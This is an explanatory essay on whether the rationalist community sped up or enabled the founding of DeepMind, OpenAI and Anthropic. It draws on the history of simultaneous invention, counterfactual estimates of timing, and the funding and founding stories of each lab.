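# Would frontier AI labs have arisen without the rationalist community?

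## The claim and the people it concerns

The rationalist community is a loose network that formed in the late 2000s around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. Its members write about how people reason badly and how they might reason better. Many have long expected artificial intelligence to surpass human intelligence one day, with a serious risk of catastrophe. Some members, and some people close to them, helped to inspire, connect or fund the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three companies that went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. How much difference that made is disputed.

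Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, argued one side of the question in early 2023, in a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted in the Marginal Revolution post *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He thought that three things had played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of the three laboratories: the rationalist community, ideas about AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), and effective altruism, a related movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He wrote that this had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that powerful AI would arrive much sooner than it would have without these influences.

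Others answer that the technology was coming anyway. Chips were getting cheaper every year, the Turing test and Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov had made the idea of a thinking machine familiar, and authors such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were already projecting when computers would match people. On this view, Yudkowsky and his circle sped up the process, and the founders and funders they brought together would otherwise have found other partners, perhaps somewhat later. Both sides can accept that the circle had some effect, and their guesses at its size range from about six months to about five years.

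Habryka regretted the influence he described and would have felt better about a world in which none of the three laboratories existed, though he was quite uncertain of that. In the same Marginal Revolution post of April 2023, Cowen agreed that the influence was real but did not share the regret, writing that he would give Habryka's comments "a different valence". He found it remarkable how much these movements had achieved, congratulated them, and added that ideas often lie behind technology. He also cited Anthropic, which had just announced that it was raising $5 billion and meant to outdo OpenAI, as an example of what founding such a laboratory leads to once all the parties have reacted to one another.

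Two of Cowen's remarks bear on the size of the effect as well as its merit. He held that interest in funding AI safety is inseparable from AI progress, because without progress there is no real interest in safety. If he is right, improvements in AI systems brought money and attention to the people who had warned about them, and their prominence in 2023 would be a poor guide to their influence in 2010 or 2015. Cowen does not draw this inference himself. He also called the people who warn of doom the greatest accelerationists in practice, arguing that talk of existential risk hands AI to the national security establishment. That claim concerns politics after the labs existed, so a reader can reject it and still agree with Habryka about who helped found them.

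Cowen does not explain what would have happened otherwise, so his agreement with Habryka is more a second opinion than a second piece of evidence. It does show that people can agree on exactly how early AI arrived while disagreeing about whether that was a disaster or a blessing.

### Who counts as a rationalist

In the narrow sense, the rationalists are Yudkowsky, the regulars of LessWrong, and the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, most of them originally for a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. LessWrong opened in 2009 as a home for the essays and their readers.

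The wide sense adds the effective altruists, including some very rich donors, and writers on AI risk such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. These circles overlap a great deal but are not one group. Bostrom was publishing on machine superintelligence in the 1990s, a decade before LessWrong existed, and an entrepreneur who took up the subject after reading him did not get the idea directly from the forum.

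Habryka's claim is about the wide group, since he names alignment ideas and effective altruism alongside the rationalists. Imagining history without the narrow group removes a forum, a small institute and a few hundred active people, while imagining it without the wide group also removes an academic literature and a great deal of philanthropic money, so the difference is bound to look larger. Two people who disagree sharply about "the rationalists" may therefore be imagining the removal of different things.

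A tie to the community is also a weaker thing than membership. Founders can read an essay, meet an investor at a conference or hire a researcher from the forum without thinking of themselves as rationalists at all. The three laboratories have ties of this looser kind, in differing strengths:

- **DeepMind.** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014.
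- **OpenAI.** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started it in San Francisco in 2015, as a non-profit research laboratory.
- **Anthropic.** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a group of their colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021.

Habryka calls them "AGI labs", after artificial general intelligence, which means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. A more neutral name is "frontier AI lab", which means an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best of their day. That name also fits companies whose founders never cared much about AGI.

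### What the laboratories build

Whether somebody else would have built the same systems depends on what it takes to build them.

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The weights are the main part of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. A large modern network has hundreds of billions of them or more.

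Training sets the network's parameters. A program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and measures the error as a single number called the loss. It then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and changes each parameter *w* to *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers choose the network's design and the data, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows.

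Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. For the language models discussed here, a common approximation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. (Each parameter requires about two operations per fragment to produce the output and about four more to work out the correction.) OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model it published in 2020, on about 300 billion fragments, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained a hundred trillion operations a second would need about a hundred years to do this, and a thousand such chips working together without waste would need about five weeks.

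These chips are mostly GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them for video games, where a computer has to do the same small calculation for many pixels at once. Multiplying inputs by weights is the same kind of work, so GPUs turned out to be good for training neural networks too. Anyone with enough money can buy them, whatever they believe about superintelligence, which is a large part of why many people doubt that the rationalists were necessary.

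A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Given "the capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the one that actually did. To write, a program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models trained further to make their answers useful.

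Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer, or a close relative of it. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer of the kind behind ChatGPT uses an operation called attention, which compares each word with all the words before it, weights those earlier words by relevance, and blends their information in proportion. During training, the comparisons for every position in a text can run at the same time. GPUs do this kind of work well, so the transformer made it practical to train much larger models on much more text. Its inventors, who worked mainly in Google's own research groups outside DeepMind, published it in 2017.

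### The laboratories on the other side

People who think that frontier AI would have come anyway tend to point to four organisations.

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project to train very large neural networks on Google's own computers, and several of the transformer's inventors worked there. Facebook AI Research opened in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and is dismissive of predictions of AI catastrophe. Baidu, the Chinese search company, set up an institute for deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) the same year. Liang Wenfeng, the head of a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023, and within two years it was releasing models that came close to the best American ones.

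These four labs differ considerably in strength as evidence. Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and Baidu's institute were all at work before OpenAI existed, so their early work did not follow its example. DeepSeek started after ChatGPT's release, when it was already clear what to build. Its record is good evidence of how fast a capable team can follow, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone would have gone first. Google Brain is also an imperfect case, because Google owned DeepMind from 2014 and merged the two into Google DeepMind in 2023.

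### Who leads in late 2026

The order of the leading AI labs changes every few weeks and depends on the measure used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. When it released a new version on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon a day later and claimed first place with 59 points, after a year in which OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly led.

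Google's short lead ended in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place and Gemini 4 Carbon, now at 60, had slipped to third, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that at a more reasonable setting it ties with its closest competitor at 62.

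Rankings from Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, give a different picture. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, reports that in the week of 23 to 29 November Google held the first three places, Meta (Facebook's parent company) was fourth, level on points with Google's third model, and Anthropic held the next six. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, came 22nd but was only 39 points behind the leader. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons.

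The Chinese laboratories look further behind on harder tests. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's October index, compared with 58 for the leading model. It was the best of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, although Moonshot had not yet released them. The gap between open-weight models and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 with the new version of the index, so much of the gap depends on the choice of tests.

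Anthropic and OpenAI are the leading labs with rationalist ties in the wide sense. The strongest labs with no known rationalist role in their founding are Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba, and Alibaba's best model ranked 26th in the Arena. Google belongs in both groups because Google DeepMind was formed from DeepMind, which had rationalist ties, and Google Brain, which had no known ones.

We can't answer the question from these tables. Companies with rationalist ties rank at or near the top, but that doesn't show that the ties put them there. Meta's fourth place and Moonshot's 22nd don't show how either company would have done on its own, because both trained these models after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had come out.

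## What "it would have happened anyway" means and how to test it

The claim that frontier AI would have happened anyway can mean that somebody would have built it eventually, that it would have arrived at about the same date, or that the companies building it would have had much the same aims and safety practices. People easily confuse these claims about existence, date and character because there is plenty of evidence for the first, and it seems to settle the other two.

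"It would have happened anyway" could be true of frontier AI even if its timing and the labs' attention to safety would have been different. Imagine a history in which Google and Microsoft arrive at large language models while trying to improve translation and search, and sell them to businesses as a cloud service. Nobody at either company talks about AGI or sets up a team to study whether a model might deceive its makers. Frontier AI exists in that history, and it might have come in the same year as in ours or six years later. A reader who cares mostly about safety could find that history alarming even if the dates matched exactly.

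The history of aeroplanes illustrates the difference between affecting whether a technology exists and affecting when it arrives. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argues that aviation didn't depend on the Wright brothers, because although they flew first, Glenn Curtiss and others quickly built better machines. He also argues that the Wrights' patent lawsuits delayed those better machines by more than a decade. If he is right about both (critics dispute his account of the Wrights), the brothers made little difference to whether there would be aeroplanes and a large difference to when there would be good ones.

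Matt Clancy, who writes a running review of research on innovation, takes a similar view of technology in general. According to the Progress Forum's digest *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, he thinks a different history would probably have changed the timing, order and details of technologies but still led to similar kinds. That view is compatible with Habryka's about the founding of the AI labs.

### Measuring a change of date

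The speed-up from some influence is

speed-up = *T*(without) − *T*(actual),

where *T*(actual) is the date at which a milestone came and *T*(without) is the date at which it would have come if the influence had been absent. A positive number means that the influence brought the milestone forward. A negative one means that it held the milestone back, as the Wrights' lawsuits would have done. Nobody can observe *T*(without), so every speed-up is an estimate.

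The answer also depends heavily on which milestone we choose. Suppose, using invented dates, that some founders read about superintelligence and open the first serious AGI lab in 2010, and a model that can pass a law exam arrives in 2023. Without that reading, the first such lab would have opened in 2020 and the model would have arrived in 2025. In this example, the reading sped up the start of serious AGI research by ten years and the law exam model by two.

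The gap shrinks because the late lab starts with the chips of 2020, which are far cheaper for the same work, and with ten years of methods that people developed just to label photographs or translate web pages. (Computing power that is already cheap when someone finds a use for it is called a hardware overhang.) The early lab spent much of its first decade waiting for those chips and methods. In this invented world, the founders' reading brought AGI research forward by a decade, but it would be misleading to imply that it brought AGI forward by as much.

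So guesses of six months and five years need not conflict. One person may be thinking of what models could do by 2025, and the other of the year somebody first spent a lot of money on the idea.

### Independent cases and follower cases

Nobody can run history again without the rationalists. The nearest substitute is to look for people who did the same things without them.

Testing this claim for any lab or result means asking where the founders got their aim, who funded the work, where the staff came from, who developed the method, and whether the lab committed itself before or after a rationalist-linked lab had demonstrated the approach. The relevant date is when people committed substantial money and staff to the project, since a model can come out a year or more after the decision to build it. A case is independent if neither its founding nor its direction came from rationalist-linked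 people or labs. It is a follower if it has no rationalist ties of its own but took its direction from what a rationalist-linked lab had published or sold.

Only independent cases are direct evidence about a world without the rationalists. A follower starts out knowing that the technology can be built, roughly how to build it, and often that customers will pay for it. Without the lab that went first, the follower would lack that knowledge, so we can't infer from its success whether it would have gone ahead alone.

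Many labs fit both categories. DeepSeek, for example, is independent in its founder's background but a follower in its timing. It is better to classify each aspect separately than to choose one label for the whole company.

The test has a weakness, which Clancy describes for research in general in *How common is independent discovery?*. Once a result is public, the people most able to find it themselves tend to hear about it and stop looking. If a team at Google would have built something like GPT-3 in 2021, it lost the chance to show this when OpenAI published in 2020. An independent case is therefore strong evidence that a result would have happened anyway, while a lack of independent cases after 2020 is only weak evidence against it. The most informative years are the ones before the rationalist-linked labs had produced much.

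### Simultaneous invention

People who think that inventions don't depend on their inventors usually start with the many inventions that two or more people made independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), lists 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). It concludes that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made by only one person needed a special explanation. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, puts Merton's own collection at 261 cases.

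Lemley draws on this work to argue that two or more teams come up with almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. He says this happens because many people notice the same demand, a cheaper input such as a better battery suddenly makes an old idea practical, and each invention is a small step from shared knowledge. All of these reasons apply to AI, where the cheaper input has been GPUs.

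The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because of how the cases got onto the lists. Ogburn and Thomas collected inventions with more than one claimant, so their 148 cases can't tell us what share of all inventions had one. Some of their pairs are also far apart in time. Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas and dust, and Laplace did so in 1796. Mendel worked out his laws of heredity in 1865, and three other botanists reached some of the same results in 1900. (Biologists had mostly ignored Mendel's paper, so without him the first discovery would have come 35 years later and modern genetics perhaps hardly later at all.)

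Lemley's case histories cover famous inventions such as the steam engine, the steamboat and the cotton gin. Famous inventions tend to be ones that many people wanted, and those are the most likely to attract rival inventors. He also defines inventions broadly, saying that Watt contributed a particular version of the steam engine rather than the idea of one. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, that he had his facts wrong about Watt, Edison, the Wrights and others. Lemley rejected the criticism. Some of this kind of disagreement comes from how specifically people describe an invention. Many more people could have invented "a machine that writes fluent text" than "a 175-billion-parameter transformer in 2020".

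Clancy looks instead for studies that count all the work in a field, including the work nobody duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests about a 2.5 per cent risk of being beaten over the whole life of a project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. For American patents he gets about 0.02 per cent, by dividing 1,329 official disputes over who invented first by 6.3 million patents.

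These rates give a rough way to estimate delay. If somebody else has a constant chance *p* of producing a missing idea each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 to 3 per cent, Clancy finds a 54 to 67 per cent chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years. But important ideas attract more people, so he suggests that 10 per cent a year might be plausible for them, which lowers the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12 per cent.

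The same formula shows how far apart existence and date can be. At 10 per cent a year somebody will very probably have the idea within twenty years, yet there is an even chance of waiting more than six and a half. Applied to the guesses about AI, an even chance of a delay longer than six months implies that *p* is about 75 per cent a year, and an even chance of a delay longer than five years implies about 13 per cent. Even at 13 per cent, somebody has the idea within twenty years about 94 times in a hundred. People at the two ends of the range can therefore agree that frontier AI was coming and disagree a great deal about how many others were close to it. (A constant *p* is surely wrong for AI, since falling chip prices bring in more people every year. That should shorten the long delays.)

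Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are the ones that turn out to be important but don't look important beforehand, because few people try them. The rationalists' influence therefore depends heavily on whether training ever larger language models looked promising to outsiders before OpenAI did it. If it did, plenty of people would have tried it, but if it looked like an expensive way to generate flawed text, a few believers could have made it happen years sooner.

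Merton was more careful about inevitability than some of the people who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If the number of people working on a problem falls far enough, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought a scientific genius did the work of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. A network that draws more talented people to a problem could similarly speed up its solution without any of them being irreplaceable.

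### Inventions that nobody made

A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't. Even if half of all feasible technologies never appeared, the list could still include many that several people invented at the same time, and a historian relying on it would wrongly conclude that every feasible technology gets invented.

*No True Scotland*, by the blogger criticalmaas, describes a related gap in the record of what people did make. In the second century the Kushan rulers built wooden towers at what is now Peshawar, by some accounts 400 to 700 feet high, which lightning eventually burned down. Surviving stone buildings shape our idea of what ancient societies could do, so we leave paths of development that left no ruins out of the comparison. The essay also warns against circular reasoning. If we count a society as a civilisation only when it has monuments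 and a standing army, we will find that all civilisations have them.

Periods when war or politics separated scientists are a fairer test, because both sides kept records. American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War, and Clancy cites work by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on how far their research diverged. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow whose students included Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did much less in the subfields the two men led than the size of the American profession would suggest. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. So a small group with a strong teacher can develop a subject that equally able people elsewhere mostly neglect for decades. Clancy adds that the effect on the overall quality of mathematics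 is far from clear, perhaps because both sides found the most important ideas.

### The Mechanize essay and the case of solar power

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make the strongest recent claim of inevitability. They argue that physical limits and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilisation, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now. Their evidence is simultaneous invention and the similarities between societies that developed separately. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a monarch, much as Spain did. The Aztec comparison is open to the objection about circularity, since Barnett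 and his co-authors chose a society that resembled Spain.

They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) describes as dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", and it ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. If full automation is coming whatever anyone does, the company bears little responsibility for hastening it. That stake in the answer is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, rejects total determinism and thinks people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

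In one example, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they take this short gap as a sign that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are right. But OpenAI is one of the labs that might not have been founded without the rationalist community. The gap shows how quickly OpenAI used the chips, not how long Google or Meta would have taken in its absence. We would also expect a two-year gap if OpenAI had sped up development a great deal.

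The authors also accept, despite their title, that people can affect when a technology arrives. They write that people who put barriers in its way "will only delay the inevitable". A claim that someone sped up a technology requires only that it would have arrived later without them.

Critics of this kind of determinism often point to solar and nuclear power. By the 1970s solar panels worked and nuclear plants were running, yet US investment in both stalled for decades. Barnett and colleagues respond only to the nuclear example. They argue that a society can easily hold back a technology when it has good substitutes, and Americans had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power. Their example of a technology with no substitute is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

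That answer works well for AI now, when companies and governments badly want it, but less well for the years before ChatGPT. A company that wanted better translation or search results in 2018 could get them from smaller, specialised models, so a huge general-purpose model had substitutes in the sense that Barnett and colleagues mean. Solar power may be the closer comparison for that period. Panels were expensive for most of the stall, but they get cheaper largely as factories make more of them, so weak interest helped keep the price up. Solar power eventually became cheap, decades after the first working panels.

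## What rationalists contributed to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

AGI had even less of a market in 2010 than solar power had in the 1970s. Nobody had a working product, and most AI researchers thought human-level machines were too distant to be worth discussing. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used to raise AGI and its dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, and he told TIME that a lot of people found the subject "completely bonkers". In those conditions, a single introduction or cheque could matter a great deal. Whether the rationalists' help mattered depends on what each lab got from them and who else would have offered it.

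### Where DeepMind's founders got the idea

The oldest link goes back to 2000, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at Webmind, a New York start-up where Legg was working. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who headed the company, recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Webmind was already trying to build AGI alongside its commercial products. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit he showed Goertzel a programming language called Flare, which he was designing so that he could build AGI himself. It is hard to guess whether the visit would have pushed a young engineer at the company towards building AGI or away from it, and Legg was already working for people who wanted to build it.

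Legg himself gives the credit to Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read in 2001. He came to believe its claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades, as he is quoted saying in IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. He concluded that human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He gave that forecast in a LessWrong interview in 2011 and still held to it when TIME spoke to him in 2023. Kurzweil's book and Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) both came out before the Singularity Institute existed.

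In 2003 Legg went back to university, starting a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had recently described an ideal intelligent agent called AIXI. One part of AIXI predicts what comes next by considering every program that could have produced what the agent has seen so far and giving more weight to shorter programs, a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The other part searches for the actions predicted to bring the most reward. No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs.

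Legg and Hutter turned the idea into a definition of intelligence. An agent *π* has the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate, such as a maze or a board game. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. To score well, an agent has to succeed in a great many different environments, which is what the "general" in AGI means.

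The definition relies on *K*, which nobody can compute in general and whose value depends on which computer runs the programs. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the definition in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg admitted both problems and said he now prefers human intelligence as a yardstick. He still thought the theory was right on one important point, that an extremely good predictor of sequences solves much of the problem of building a general agent, and he regards today's large language models as predictors of that kind. He had reached this view in academic work finished in 2008, a year before LessWrong opened.

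So the forum can't have been the source of Legg's aim. The Singularity Institute is harder to rule out, because few people took AGI seriously in those years and they often met. The institute's Canadian branch gave Legg's thesis a prize, and Goertzel was the institute's head of research for a time. Still, Hutter based his theory on Solomonoff's and took nothing from Yudkowsky.

Demis Hassabis is an even clearer case of someone who came to AI independently of the rationalists. He was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 12, according to TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, and has always been obsessed with what intelligence is and how to increase it. He taught his Amiga home computer to play the board game Othello, and later programmed *Theme Park*, a video game with simple simulated visitors. By the time he started DeepMind he had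 a slogan, which AI Book Review quotes: "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else." The reviewer adds that few people talked this way in 2010. The founders didn't need rationalists to introduce them, since Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 as researchers at University College London, and the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a childhood friend of Hassabis.

These people would probably still have wanted to build AGI if Yudkowsky had never written anything, but Goertzel's career suggests that wanting it was not enough. He had the same ambition ten years earlier and has organised a yearly AGI conference since 2006, without producing anything like DeepMind.

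### The introduction to Peter Thiel

DeepMind's founders lacked money. Hassabis wanted to stay in London, but the only potential investors there were a few wealthy individuals, according to Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. So he and Legg looked for funding in America. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which also follows Mallaby, describes how Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran for people who expected superhuman AI. Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel.

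Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was already a donor to the Singularity Institute. His firm, Founders Fund, backed DeepMind. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, puts the investment at $2.25 million. Hagey conducted more than two hundred interviews for the book, according to W. W. Norton's page on it. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Both writers relied heavily on people's memories of events long past, so the introduction itself is more certain than its exact details.

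Probably not much would have changed if Yudkowsky hadn't made the introduction. Legg was already familiar with this community, Thiel was accessible, and somebody else at the conference could have introduced them. Without the Singularity Institute, though, there would have been no conference, which was the obvious place for two unknown researchers from London to meet a rich man who already took AGI seriously. It is also plausible that Thiel would have been less receptive without several years of contact with Yudkowsky, though nobody has a way to measure that effect.

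Thiel's reasons for investing are a clue to how easily another investor could have replaced him. According to *Book review*, a more detailed discussion of Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because doing so was contrarian. By late 2012 he had declined to invest further because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understands the first complaint but finds the second bizarre for 2012.

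Thiel's complaint may have been bizarre as a description of public opinion, but it makes more sense if he meant investors and large technology companies. In that case, DeepMind needed an eccentric backer for only about two years. If it had failed to raise money in 2010, it could have survived on small investments from London, or its founders could have stayed in their university jobs and tried again in 2012 or 2013. That suggests the company would have been delayed by perhaps two or three years at worst. The delay to AI itself would have been shorter because of the hardware overhang. This estimate assumes that DeepMind's early work did little to change the attitudes of investors and technology companies, which is roughly right for 2012 but less so afterwards.

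Accounts of DeepMind's funding can exaggerate how much came from people in the network. They often list Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on AI risk, alongside Thiel. When one writer named the two of them as the company's funders, Tallinn replied that this was misleading. His fund skipped the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm with no particular interest in rationalism, also invested before the sale to Google. Other investors could easily have covered Tallinn's share by then, whereas Thiel invested when few others were offering money.

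### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI began largely as a response to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who was running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world, and thought he could recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and, from public records, in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

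Altman argued that AI was coming anyway, as people now argue about OpenAI itself, but he took this as a reason to act. He expected Google to build it, and wanted to change who built it first and what they did afterwards. Even if he was right that nobody could stop AI, beating Google meant building it sooner than Google would have, unless his plan also slowed Google down.

Yudkowsky agreed that AI was inevitable. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science writer John Horgan that he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. If it had been up to him, he too would have started a Manhattan Project for AI, but on an island and without publishing the work, so that the research wouldn't automatically bring the end of the world closer. Altman and Musk, by contrast, wanted an organisation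 that would be open, at least to begin with.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its non-profit mission, and the case came to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On his first day of testimony, he traced the company's founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. When Musk objected, he said, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk's conclusion that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source non-profit".

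This account leaves out the rationalists. Musk also testified that he had worried about AI since childhood, and that he came up with the idea and the name for OpenAI and recruited the key people, according to TechYes' *Elon musk sam altman trial day one* (2026). He mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* to explain his hopes and fears to the jury. If his worry does date from childhood, he didn't obviously need a web forum to alert him to the dangers of AI.

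This testimony may be unreliable, because Musk was trying to win a case about OpenAI's charitable purpose and it helped him to say he had founded it to save humanity. (The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).) He was also recalling a private conversation from over a decade earlier. But evidence from 2015 broadly supports his account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described material filed before the trial in which Musk and Altman agreed that year to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies that Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg controlled.

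Within Google, Musk was also particularly afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if it won with what he called its philosophy of one mind to rule the world. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled that he worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". On the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined.

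The links depend on one another, which complicates the counterfactual. If Thiel's money was necessary for DeepMind, and DeepMind was a large part of why Musk paid for OpenAI, then without the rationalists in 2010 there would also have been less reason to found OpenAI in 2015, though still some. Altman's first email mentions only Google, and Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. Google would have looked formidable even without DeepMind, though possibly less sinister.

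### What OpenAI's founders had read

Ideas from the wider rationalist circle reached the founders before OpenAI existed. Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, LessWrong's copy of the emails, also points out that both men had read it. Brockman had belonged to a LessWrong reading group, which shows that he knew the ideas but not that they brought him to OpenAI.

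People can differ over how much of Bostrom's influence to credit to Yudkowsky. Goertzel, who has disagreed with Yudkowsky for decades and has no motive to flatter him, thinks Yudkowsky had aired every idea in *Superintelligence* earlier and more thoroughly, in less academic language. If so, the book might have contained less or come out later without Yudkowsky. But Bostrom had his own interest in the subject before LessWrong, and an Oxford professor's book could reach people who would never have read a long series of blog posts.

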